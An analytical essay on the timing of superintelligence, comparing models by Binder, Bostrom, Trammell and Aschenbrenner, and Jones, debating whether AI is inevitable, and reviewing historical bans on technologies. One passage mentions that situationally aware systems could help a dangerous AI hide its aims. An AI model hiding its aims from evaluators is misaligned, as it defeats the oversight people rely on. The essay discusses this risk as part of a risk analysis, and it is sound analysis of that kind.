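The two rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same AI system. The example below assumes a launch risk of 10%. As a stand-in for $h$, it uses the non-AI risk implied by Ord's estimates, which is about 7.4% a century, or 0.077% a year. Neither Binder nor Bostrom makes this comparison, and the figures below come from putting these numbers into their rules.

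| | Binder: humanity's survival | Bostrom: people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard while waiting | 0.077% a year | 2.5% a year |
| Fall in AI risk that makes waiting worthwhile | over 0.07 points a year | over 2.2 points a year |
| Best delay if AI risk falls by 5% of its level each year | 37 years | none |
| AI risk at launch in that case | 1.5% | 10% |

The rates in the second row differ thirtyfold because the two models count different deaths. A death from a heart attack doesn't change humanity's chance of survival, so it adds nothing to $h$. In Bostrom's model, the person who died has lost a chance of another 1,400 years of life, and somebody else's birth doesn't make up for that. Even with the more realistic death rate of 0.8%, AI risk would have to fall by about 0.6 percentage points a year to justify waiting, nine times as fast as in Binder's model.

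Binder's model ignores the value lost by delaying a good future, which "Astronomical Waste" found to be enormous but small compared with the value of reducing existential risk. It also assumes that a successful launch ends the background risk. If some of that risk remained, the launch would achieve less and people could reasonably wait longer.

In this model, eventually building superintelligence is better than never building it, even if the launch is very dangerous, unless people can make $h$ fall towards zero fast enough. A permanent ban therefore makes sense only if people also have a way to make the rest of the world steadily safer.

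The hazard $h$ also depends on who is deciding. A government that cared only about its own survival, and put its chance of being destroyed by enemies at 1% a year, would set $h$ at 1%. If AI risk were falling by 10% a year, the government would launch when the risk fell to 8.7%. For humanity as a whole, with $h$ at 0.077%, the right time to launch would be when the risk fell to 0.7%.

### Getting through a dangerous period faster

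The background hazard is constant in Binder's simple rule, but new technology can raise or lower it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask how the speed of technological progress affects humanity's chance of long-term survival.

In their first model, the hazard rate $\delta$ depends only on the level of technology, $A$. Total risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

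$$X=\int\frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA,$$

where $\dot A$ is the speed of progress. The probability of long-term survival is $e^{-X}$. Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage with a hazard of 0.1% a year. If the stage takes a century, the chance of a catastrophe is 9.5%. At twice the speed it takes 50 years, and the chance is 4.9%. Faster progress may raise the hazard in the short run by bringing a dangerous stage closer, but it lowers the total.

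This works only if the world eventually becomes safer. If the hazard never falls far enough, a catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances. Stagnating at a level of technology that carries some danger also leads to catastrophe eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine the world returning to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

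Their second model offers a reason to expect greater safety. Society can produce at most $A$, but can choose to consume only a fraction $x$ of it, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard is

$$\delta=\bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta},\qquad \beta>\alpha>0,\quad \beta>1,$$

so technology makes the world more dangerous unless people give up consumption. A poor society has urgent uses for its money and accepts the danger. In a rich one, a little less consumption hardly matters, while people have more to lose by dying, so it pays for safety. If extra consumption loses value quickly enough as people get richer, the hazard rises at first and later falls fast enough for humanity to have a real chance of surviving indefinitely. Economists call a rise and fall of this kind a Kuznets curve.

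Thorstad criticised an earlier version of this argument, partly because the danger in it came from consumption and not from technology. In the new version technology raises the hazard directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this change answers his criticism. But the new version still assumes a planner who chooses the best policy for everyone, and rival governments don't behave like one.

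Superintelligence fits the argument poorly for two other reasons. First, the result requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology accelerates but safety policies improve at a rate independent of it, and humanity's chance of survival drops from positive to zero. An AI race could resemble that example, since faster chips don't speed up legislation or treaty negotiations.

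Second, most of the danger from superintelligence is a transition risk, which comes from developing the technology. If development carries the same chance of disaster whenever it happens, doing it sooner changes only when the disaster might happen, and never doing it avoids the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that without a policy response, acceleration could raise or lower such risks, although good policy widens the conditions in which acceleration reduces them. Their paper is therefore a stronger argument against general stagnation than for building superintelligence soon.

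### How much risk is wealth worth?

Besides longer lives and greater safety, AI could bring faster economic growth. In a 2024 paper, "The A.I. Dilemma", the economist Charles Jones asked how much danger people should accept in return for that growth. As Houlden explains in a summary for non-economists, *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), Jones imagines that people can switch AI on for a period they choose in advance. While it runs, the economy grows unusually fast, but each year brings some risk of extinction. After they switch it off, growth stops.

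Bostrom reports that the best length of time to run AI before switching it off depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In a simplified calculation, AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year, and a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. The planner weighs people's well-being after the switch-off against the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy it.

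If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the planner should run AI for 40 years. People end up about 55 times richer if they survive, but there is a 33% chance that they don't. If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, the planner should run AI for about four and a half years, with a 4% risk of death. If the risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, the planner should never switch AI on in either case.

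According to Bostrom, Jones finds that people should tolerate a much larger total risk if AI also saves lives. A rich person may have little use for more money but can value another decade of life as much as ever. This makes medicine central to the case for speed, as it is in Bostrom's own models. Someone who expects AI to bring mainly wealth has much less reason to accept the risk.

### Objections to counting only people now alive

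In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström objects first to Bostrom's restriction to people alive today, which leaves out any concern they have for future generations. He also thinks the models misrepresent what people want for themselves. He expects that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, would reject even 1%. Bostrom's longevity figures don't refute this guess, because they measure how long people would live, not which gambles they would accept.

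In the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit similarly argues that people want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replies that love for one's children favours a later launch but love for one's parents favours an earlier one. He leaves the wish for the world to continue to an impersonal analysis he has not written. That is a large omission, since many living people presumably have that wish.

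Its strength remains uncertain. Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked the question in its plainest form did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. This evidence suggests that few people are longtermists, but not that they would accept a one-in-five chance of dying soon.

Consent is a separate problem. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a few companies or governments could launch superintelligence on everyone's behalf. Häggström thinks that requiring everybody's agreement would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should consent. He complains that the paper doesn't mention consent. When Kulveit objected that the analysis left out the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that people can study the trade-offs to inform a choice,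 whoever makes it. That is a reasonable defence of the calculations, but not of the surgery analogy as an argument for going ahead, because surgeons may not operate on a patient who refuses, even to save the patient's life.

The analogy also treats billions of people as one patient. Bostrom recognises that their interests conflict. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better than the young and comfortable. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore favours speed. He rejects the view that about 70 years is a full life and that the young, who haven't had theirs yet, should get more weight, partly because old people seem to value staying alive. In one study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year for excellent health.

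An average can also hide how gains and losses are distributed. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The build-or-never model then gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people, if survivors gain the same long lives in both cases. Most people would think it monstrous to kill nearly everyone for the benefit of the rest. A defender can reply that permitting a risky technology is different from killing people deliberately, but the model doesn't include that distinction.

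In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom generally answers objections by saying that he isolates one consideration. He wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a better and more complicated view, so its implications are worth knowing. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which an author spreads a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under criticism. The paper does state its restriction to existing people clearly, near the start and again in the conclusion, but policymakers who remember only the surgery analogy will miss how much its conclusions depend on that restriction.

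### The inputs nobody has measured

The most important unknown is how fast safety would improve during a delay. At a launch risk of 10%, Binder's rule favours waiting if safety work cuts the risk by more than about 0.7% of its current level each year. Bostrom's rule requires a cut of about 20% a year, or 6% with the more realistic death rate. Anyone who expects progress between those rates must first decide whose deaths count, because the two rules give opposite answers.

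The risk from launching superintelligence might not fall at a constant rate during a pause. It could fall faster if governments paid for much more safety research, and more slowly if companies moved their safety researchers to other work. It could even rise if better chips and algorithms accumulated in the meantime. Bostrom warns about this danger, but in his formulas the risk never increases with time.

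Other inputs are nearly as uncertain. Nobody has observed the burst of safety progress that would justify hurrying to the capability and then pausing, and nobody knows whether medicine could ever keep people alive for 1,400 years. Health economists have measured how people value extra years of life, but only within lives of ordinary length. The starting risk and the background hazard are also judgements.

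Researchers could record how often successive AI models misbehave in the same tests, but that wouldn't directly measure the probability of a catastrophe. Häggström also points to growing evidence that present systems are becoming aware of their situation, which could help a dangerous one hide its aims. Even with the hypothetical tests in Bostrom's model, people usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. If the risk fell by 5% of its current level each year, it would take more than 13 years to go from 20% to 10%, so people could wait that long and still not know from such tests whether the delay was reducing the risk.

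## What the history of invention says about inevitability

Models of the best date for superintelligence assume that people can choose the date. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that people have very little choice. The three founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy. In their view, physical constraints and economic incentives have already settled most of the future, so humanity "will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone decides now. They compare civilisation to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

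Amodei thinks people can steer technology but not stop it, whereas Barnett and colleagues think people can't steer it either. Anyone defending Amodei's view therefore can't accept all of Barnett and colleagues' argument, because people couldn't steer technology if the order of invention were fixed.

They concede that people can change when automation arrives. They write that barriers "will only delay the inevitable", and the one real choice they see is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to bring it about. Their essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers to help hasten it. But if hiring engineers speeds up automation, persuading engineers to work on something else should delay it.

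### The case for a fixed path

Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope until people learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call this structure a tech tree and say that people discover it rather than design it. They support this with two observations about the past.

Several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that manufacturers still use to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Inventions can also come soon after they become possible. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first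 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Isolated societies have also developed similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, cities laid out on grids, a concept of zero, currency, tax officials and standing armies.

Barnett and colleagues also respond to obvious counterexamples such as nuclear power, arguing that societies can easily restrict a technology that has good substitutes. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, and they give three more cases in which control failed. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but couldn't contain Protestantism, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery but smugglers took the designs abroad, and the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s but gave up within five years.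 They think AI would have no substitute because it could do every job, and that a country without it would soon fall far behind.

Printing presses, textile machines and encryption software already existed when the authorities tried to stop people from copying or using them. These cases are good evidence that a finished AI model would be hard to contain once people could download it. They are much weaker evidence about whether governments could stop companies from developing a model that nobody has built yet, since there would be nothing to smuggle.

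### How often do people invent the same thing?

People have long argued that simultaneous invention shows progress is inevitable. In a passage reprinted by (Roughly) Daily (2025), Brian Potter writes that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published about 150 examples of simultaneous invention in 1922, and that the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. Merton also noticed that scholars had repeatedly and independently arrived at the idea of multiple discovery since at least the early nineteenth century.

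Ogburn and Thomas took most of their examples from histories of science, and their list contains more discoveries than machines. Some of the matches are very close, such as Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both presenting natural selection in 1858. Others are loose. Gregor Mendel described his results on heredity in 1865, and three botanists arrived at some of the same results in 1900. That entry supports the claim that someone would have found the laws of heredity without Mendel, but it also shows that scientists overlooked an important published discovery for 35 years.

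Merton concluded that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once are "the residual cases, requiring special explanation". This is plausible because scientists who read that a rival has solved a problem usually drop it, and historians then record one discoverer where there might soon have been two.

But a list of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries made only once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* discusses Michaël Bikard's attempt to fill this gap with a database. Bikard looked for pairs of scientific papers that other authors regularly cite together in the same brackets, a sign that both report the same idea. He found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers, or a few hundredths of one per cent. That is certainly too low, since most papers get too few citations for the method to work.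 After comparing several such attempts, Clancy tentatively suggests that 2–3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous, and that an invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being reinvented within a decade.

An 8% chance per decade would make individual inventors surprisingly important. If that chance stayed constant and the original inventor had never lived, there would be a 50% chance that nobody else had made the invention after 83 years.

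The true rate for inventions may be higher. Scientists who make the same discovery can share the credit, and journals sometimes publish their papers side by side. Technological invention doesn't allow this, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. Bell got the telephone patent, and an inventor who loses such a race may leave little record. The rate must also depend heavily on how many people are working on a problem. Few people were working on heredity in 1865, while several of the world's richest companies are now trying to build advanced AI.

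### Certain to come, but when?

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, suggested that chance could account for the pattern of multiple discoveries. Suppose many researchers are working on many possible inventions, and that each invention is found independently by $\mu$ of them on average in a given period. If they succeed at random, the share of possible inventions with exactly $k$ inventors follows a Poisson distribution:

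$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}.$$

If possible inventions have an average of one inventor each, 37% have a single inventor, 26% have two or more (multiples), and 37% have none. People therefore miss more than a third of what they could have invented in that period, even though two-fifths of the inventions they do make are multiples, a share that looks like strong evidence for inevitability.

In *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own papers, Simonton reports testing this model in 1978 on the examples gathered by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. It predicted almost all the variation in how many people had made each discovery. He concluded that a large proportion of possible discoveries fail completely, and that scientific and technological advance is therefore "to a large measure indeterminate". In 1979, he compared three explanations using 579 multiples and 789 scientists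 and inventors. Chance did best, followed by the zeitgeist (the idea that the times produce the discovery), then individual genius.

Nobody can count the inventions that had no inventor, so their number has to be estimated from the rest of the distribution. In a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, the ratio of triples to doubles is $\mu/3$. About 90 entries on Ogburn and Thomas's list name two people and about 35 name three, so $\mu$ is roughly 1.2 and the missed share is about 30%. This estimate extrapolates from discoveries that historians noticed to ones that nobody made.

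The missed share also applies to only one period. If people keep looking at the same rate, the share still missing after $n$ periods is $e^{-\mu n}$. If the average $\mu$ is one, that share falls to 5% after three periods and 0.005% after ten. Simonton is therefore right that chance largely determines which inventions exist at a given date, but his model also implies that nearly all of them will exist eventually.

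Even if an invention is inevitable, its date can still vary widely by chance. If each period lasts 20 years, half of all inventions arrive within 14 years of becoming possible, but one in ten takes more than 46 years and one in twenty takes more than 60.

These results depend on simplifying assumptions. *Busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a blog post that applies the same model to mathematical proofs, assumes that a theorem never gets easier to prove, that each person's success is independent of the others', and that all theorems are equally hard. The last assumption is plainly untrue of inventions, and the table below shows how much differences in difficulty matter. In both columns, a possible invention has one inventor per period on average, but in the last column half the inventions are easy, with an average of 1.9 inventors, and half are hard, with an average of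 0.1.

| Periods elapsed | Still missing if all are equally hard | Still missing if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 53% |
| 2 | 14% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% |

If inventions vary in difficulty, many can go uninvented for a very long time even though others are invented repeatedly. But an invention may get easier as its ingredients become cheaper, in which case the wait is shorter than the model predicts. This is probably true of AI, since chips and training methods have both improved quickly.

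Some inventions do seem to arrive decades after they become possible. In another extract on (Roughly) Daily, Potter cites the historian Joan Bromberg's finding that everything needed for the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined it. Potter thinks such delays are, or at least may be, common. GPT-4 appeared within two years of its ingredients, but one quick case doesn't show that invention is usually quick.

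### Inevitable inventions in a different order

Even if people are certain to make two inventions eventually, either might come first unless one is needed for the other. Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, makes this point against Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*. He accepts that most technologies depend on earlier ones but denies that this fixes the whole sequence. "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields", he writes.

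Price's model makes it possible to put a number on this. Suppose a weapon and a defence against it are both possible, and that researchers find the weapon at an average rate of $a$ per year and the defence at a rate of $b$. Both will arrive in the end, but the chance that the defence arrives first is

$$\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If the rates for the defence and the weapon are equal, the chance that the defence comes first is 50%. If a government doubles the rate for the defence by paying for more research, the chance rises to 67%, and if it also halves the rate for the weapon, the chance rises to 80%. So although simultaneous discovery suggests that many people can make a given invention, it doesn't support the claim that humanity will develop technologies in roughly the same order whatever people do.

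This has limits for AI. A defence that is itself a product of advanced AI can't come before it. Researchers also often can't work on a safety technique until they have a system to test it on, which was Bostrom's reason for expecting safety research to speed up once advanced AI exists.

### Toy wheels and lost concrete

Drago calls the Mechanize view technocalvinism, after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. His main historical reply concerns the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently. The Aztecs knew about wheels and put them on children's toys, but didn't use them for transport. The Maya built raised limestone roads, one more than sixty miles long, but had no carts to run on them. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people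 can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo on the animals' backs.

The toys support part of the Mechanize argument, because they suggest that people in the Americas invented the wheel on their own. They count against the further claim that people will use what they invent, but they don't show that anybody chose not to build carts. If carts would have been only slightly better than porters and canoes, people may have had little reason to build them, as Barnett and colleagues could have predicted from their emphasis on incentives.

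Drago's other examples are technologies that people lost. Greek craftsmen built a geared machine to track the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. The Romans made an exceptionally durable concrete that engineers have only recently learned to reproduce.

The gears and the concrete eventually came back, so both are examples of delay. Drago acknowledges that builders had far superior technology by then. But a delay of some 1,500 years is enough to refute the idea that important inventions always come soon after they become possible, and anyone worried about superintelligence would welcome a delay that long.

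Nobody planned these delays. The Romans didn't ban their concrete, and no Greek authority is known to have banned gears. An event can depend on luck without being under anyone's control. The lost techniques are therefore good evidence that technological progress can stall or go backwards, but almost no evidence that a government could make it do so. They also come from a world with few specialists and no printing. It would be much harder to lose a technique now that thousands of people have copies of the instructions.

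The evidence from isolated civilisations is also weaker than it looks. Mesopotamia, Egypt and China could learn from their neighbours, and societies have generally borrowed far more than they invented, so the Old World's civilisations are not all independent cases. The best comparison is between the Old World and the Americas, where people built strikingly similar things but at different times. Mesopotamians, for example, were writing more than two thousand years before anyone in Mesoamerica.

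### What would count against inevitability?

Drago also complains that the thesis is unfalsifiable. He notes that Barnett and colleagues begin with a claim about technology in general and later narrow it to technologies that bring quick and overwhelming advantages. Defenders of the theory can then count any such technology that appears as confirmation, and explain any technology that doesn't appear by saying its advantages weren't overwhelming.

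This criticism is only partly fair. The claims that invention quickly follows opportunity and that the order is roughly fixed are both testable, and the maser and the geared machine are evidence against the first. Only the narrower claim is hard to test. Somebody would have to rate the advantages of possible technologies before knowing which ones people developed, and then wait for an agreed number of years. Historians who rate them afterwards will find it hard to ignore the outcome.

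The most important problem with Barnett and colleagues' argument is that it sets no deadline for a ban to fail. They accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but say that one generation of restraint reveals little, because cloning would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage. AI would bring its advantages sooner, so they would presumably expect a ban on it to fail sooner, but they don't say how soon. Their theory already allows for delay, so without a deadline, even a thirty-year halt would be consistent with it.

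Drago's positive examples have a similar weakness. He argues that the AI boom came from choices that didn't maximise profit, such as Google's decision to publish the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and donors' support for OpenAI when it was a nonprofit. He believes these choices brought general AI decades closer. They may have, but the history of multiple discovery is a reason to suspect that somebody else would have found the same design within a few years, though there is no way to test this. Drago also has a commercial interest in the dispute, because his company builds AI meant to help individuals compete rather than replace them.

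### How competition forces adoption

Simultaneous invention explains at most why a technology becomes available, not why people would adopt one they dislike. The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered an explanation in a 2015 paper on technological determinism, the view that technology largely drives social change and follows its own path. Sociologists of technology had mostly dismissed determinism. They had studied particular inventions closely and found people arguing, changing their minds and following dead ends, with no sign of an autonomous force.

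Dafoe thinks both sides can be right at different scales. People make real choices about a particular bicycle or aeroplane, but broad patterns that nobody chose appear over centuries and across many societies. He restated his explanation in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. To the old argument against determinism that technology merely opens a door, he replied that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". If one group gains an advantage from a new technology, its rivals have to adopt it too or lose their resources to that group.

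A technology can spread without anyone wanting the result. Dafoe gives the example of farming, which seems to have made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years and brought more inequality and war. It plausibly spread anyway because farmland feeds more people than hunting grounds of the same size, so farmers could outnumber and displace their neighbours. Another example is Japan, which deliberately limited its technology for centuries until Commodore Perry arrived with American steam warships in 1853. Within about 15 years, it had begun a desperate effort to catch up.

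This seems to be the strongest argument for inevitability, because it includes a mechanism and doesn't require every invention to be easy. It also suggests that the pressure will be weak when rivals are too far away or lack the strength to exploit restraint. Japan could hold out for so long partly because it was an island under a single government, with few foreign rivals able to reach it in force.

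The size of the advantage matters as well. If two countries start with equal economies and one grows one percentage point faster, it takes about 70 years to become twice as large as the other. If it grows ten points faster, it takes about seven. A country could give up a technology with the smaller effect for decades before its government felt much pressure. Barnett and colleagues expect advanced AI to have the larger effect. If they are wrong about growth, or if the military advantage turns out to be small, a country that abstained would lose much less than they think.

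Rivals can also remove the pressure to adopt a technology by agreeing to abstain together, provided each can check on the others. In Dafoe's account, the advantage an adopter gains forces everyone else to follow, so the pressure doesn't arise if nobody adopts.

Finally, the technology has to work for the people who adopt it. A country gains nothing by building a superintelligence it can't control, so its rivals would have no advantage to match. This may not prevent a race, because governments act on the advantage they expect. Competition normally weeds out those who guess wrong, but that takes time and depends on survivors learning from the mistake, and there would be no survivors if the first uncontrolled superintelligence killed everyone.

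Dafoe still thinks effort can make a difference. He says that societies sometimes push back against a change with as much force as its supporters apply, so people should look for places where their efforts will last. He also thinks a few individuals can matter a great deal at critical moments, and gives this as a reason for his move to Google DeepMind, one of the leading competitors in AI, where he directs frontier safety and governance.

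### The inventions nobody made

A list of inventions omits everything that people could have invented but didn't. Judging inevitability from such a list is like judging the risks of starting a business by interviewing only the owners of shops that are still open. Lists of multiples are even more selective, because they include only inventions that people made independently at least twice.

Delays are subject to the same bias. Historians can measure how long the maser took because somebody eventually built it. An invention that became possible in 1950 but still doesn't exist is missing from the record, even though its delay already exceeds seventy years. Recorded delays are therefore shorter on average than delays overall.

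Deliberate restraint is especially easy to miss. If a laboratory drops a dangerous project before it produces anything, there may be no patent or paper, and no rival may notice. When restraint fails, the technology exists, and there is often a story about the officials who tried to stop it. Price's model can estimate how many inventions are missing, but not how many are missing because people chose not to develop them.

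### What this means for stopping AI

The history of invention gives some support to the claim that nobody can prevent advanced AI forever. Different people have often made the same invention independently, and even a small chance of success in each period adds up if people keep trying. But they may lose interest or funding. If the average number of inventors starts at one per period and halves in every later period, the average total never exceeds two, and about 14% of possible inventions never appear. The completion conjecture also depends on continued effort, and past inventions cannot show whether that effort will always continue.

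The claim that no halt would last long is harder to defend as a general law, because gaps of decades and even centuries have been common. But most of those gaps came from neglect, isolation or collapse, when few people were looking for the invention. Hardly any involved a technology that rich companies and powerful governments were competing to build, so they are a poor guide to how long a ban on advanced AI would last. Evidence about that has to come from technologies that people wanted but authorities restricted.

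The best-supported claim is that no firm or country can stop AI by itself. Suppose five equally capable companies are working independently, and the first success would take four years on average. If one gives up, the average rises to only five years, but if all five cut their rate of progress by nine-tenths, it rises to 40. Dafoe's mechanism supports the same claim, since a country that abstains alone may lose power to those that don't. Both arguments imply that a joint halt could achieve far more than a unilateral one.

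Some people who call advanced AI inevitable mean that halting it is possible but would demand too much. Records of who invented something and when don't help settle this, because they don't include what preventing the invention would have required. The failed controls on machinery and encryption show that bans can be evaded, but not what it would have taken to make them work or whether that would have been worthwhile.

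## Technologies that were banned, delayed or abandoned

Several researchers have searched history for cases where people held back a technology that somebody wanted, mostly to find out whether the same could happen with AI. They found quite a few, but in most of the clearest successes, hardly anyone wanted the technology very much.

### How researchers chose their cases

Sandberg sorts past attempts to control technologies into more and less successful ones. He sets aside two popular examples, the Chinese bans on overseas trade and the Ottoman ban on printing, because how long they lasted and what effects they had are so debatable. He gives more space to failures than the other writers discussed here do.

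*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists technologies that Grace guesses are valuable but people have pursued much more slowly than they could have, because of worries about safety or ethics. Her examples range from nuclear energy to one of her own surveys, where she estimates that ethics and data rules took up perhaps more than half the effort. She says she had no time to review other candidates. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, commented that the ways of slowing AI in Grace's essay differ widely in kind. Her historical examples do too, since a delayed vaccine trial has little in common with an abandoned weapon.

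AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, uses a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if somebody might have expected to gain a lot from a technology and gave it up because of harms that would fall mainly on others. To find cases, the group brainstormed, asked other people and picked promising examples. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group had investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering (here, deliberately cooling the climate) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. It lists eleven more that the group had not investigated.

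*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal researcher Matthijs Maas, has the broadest list. It includes unintended delays. English investors, for example, neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. It also includes projects that governments dropped for reasons other than danger, such as OGAS, an early Soviet version of the internet.

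These lists can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it works, because the researchers mostly looked for cases where it had worked.

They also combine different kinds of success. A ban may prevent a technology, delay it or limit how many people have it. These differences matter for AI, according to Rick Korzekwa, who summed up the three investigated cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* Two nuclear power plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so building fewer of them helps. But a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case limiting the number of builders would not be enough.

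### Cloned and gene-edited humans

After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, most countries condemned and banned human reproductive cloning. Nobody has since produced a confirmed human clone. Sandberg thinks the restriction has worked simply because there is so little demand.

Demand for editing the genes of embryos could be much greater, because many parents would like to spare their children a disease. The children would pass the changes on to their own children. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Grace considers embryo editing a notable example of restraint, because countries have barely pursued it even though it could make them more competitive, and they did not need an explicit agreement to hold back. Sandberg cites He Jiankui's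 experiment in support of the completion conjecture, as an example of somebody eventually doing whatever is possible.

People who disagree about the gene-editing ban are judging it by different standards. The ban failed to prevent the first use, but it has kept the practice extremely rare, which is most of what its supporters wanted. Rarity would not be enough for a technology whose first use could be catastrophic.

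### Weather and lasers as weapons

During the Vietnam War, American forces seeded clouds to make rain fall on enemy supply routes. The operation stopped in 1972, before the Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 prohibited hostile changes to the environment with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. Maas nevertheless credits treaties with ending the weather programmes of that period. Sandberg describes the technique as limited and unreliable, and says nobody has yet made weather modification militarily useful. The difficulty of controlling the weather may have deterred armies as much as the convention did.

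The ban on blinding lasers is a better test, because the International Committee of the Red Cross thought that armies were about to acquire them. States adopted a protocol against weapons designed to blind people in October 1995, and it came into force in July 1998. The Red Cross said this was the first time since the ban on exploding bullets in 1868 that states had banned a weapon of military interest before its use in battle. Most states have supported the protocol, and armies seem to have little interest in such weapons. But armies have developed lasers that dazzle people, and Sandberg thinks these may partly get round the protocol.

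The ban on blinding lasers shows that states can agree to prohibit a weapon before it has hurt anyone. But armies gave up little by accepting the ban, since they had many other ways to disable an enemy.

### Biological and nuclear weapons

States had much stronger reasons to want biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing or stockpiling them, but it created no body of inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it but kept developing them in secret. Russia's president acknowledged this only in 1992, so an observer in 1975 might well have counted the ban as a success.

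Jeffrey Heninger, who did the three case studies, notes in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that no country openly has a biological weapons programme today. Sandberg thinks the strong taboo still limits the spread of these weapons, for now. The convention has therefore probably reduced the number of programmes, but it didn't stop one of the two governments best able to run a large programme from doing so.

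In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only about ten have them today. By Maas's count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes. If about ten succeeded, roughly 70% ended without a bomb. This is one of the few cases where someone has counted the attempts as well as the successes, but the count includes programmes that governments only considered, which were easier to abandon than those they had funded.

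The basic science of nuclear weapons leaked early, so governments had to control materials and equipment instead. These controls are practical because uranium enrichment requires large, specialised facilities. Sandberg thinks political pressure mattered even more than the legal restrictions. Heninger says test bans probably kept bombs from growing more powerful, since the largest bomb ever exploded was tested in 1961.

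He argues from such cases that it is much easier to stop people from inventing something than to stop them from copying it. He counts only the United States and France as having developed the bomb independently. That would favour halting AI before anyone has built the dangerous version. But nobody stopped the first nuclear bomb. Leo Szilard and other physicists arranged to keep some research out of the journals so that it wouldn't help Germany, which slowed the German project but not the American one. The treaties came later and limited the spread of a weapon that already existed.

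### Forty-five years without a new generation of reactors

Nuclear power is the case where researchers have best measured the harm caused by restraint. In 1973, the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. The United States has completed only two reactors begun after 1978, both started in 2013 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

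Opponents of nuclear power never won a national ban in the United States. Local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, and their movement grew. Meanwhile, the national regulator kept adding safety rules, sometimes while reactors were under construction. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Korzekwa suggests that regulators kept tightening the rules partly because the public blames them if they approve something that goes wrong, but gives them little credit if it goes well and doesn't hold them responsible for benefits they prevent.

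AI Impacts estimates that the United States would save \$16 billion a year, about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity, if nuclear plants replaced coal for a fifth of its electricity supply. This would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. The estimate assumes that different rules would make nuclear power \$20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. Compared with natural gas, nuclear power would save almost no money but would still prevent about 2,000 deaths a year.

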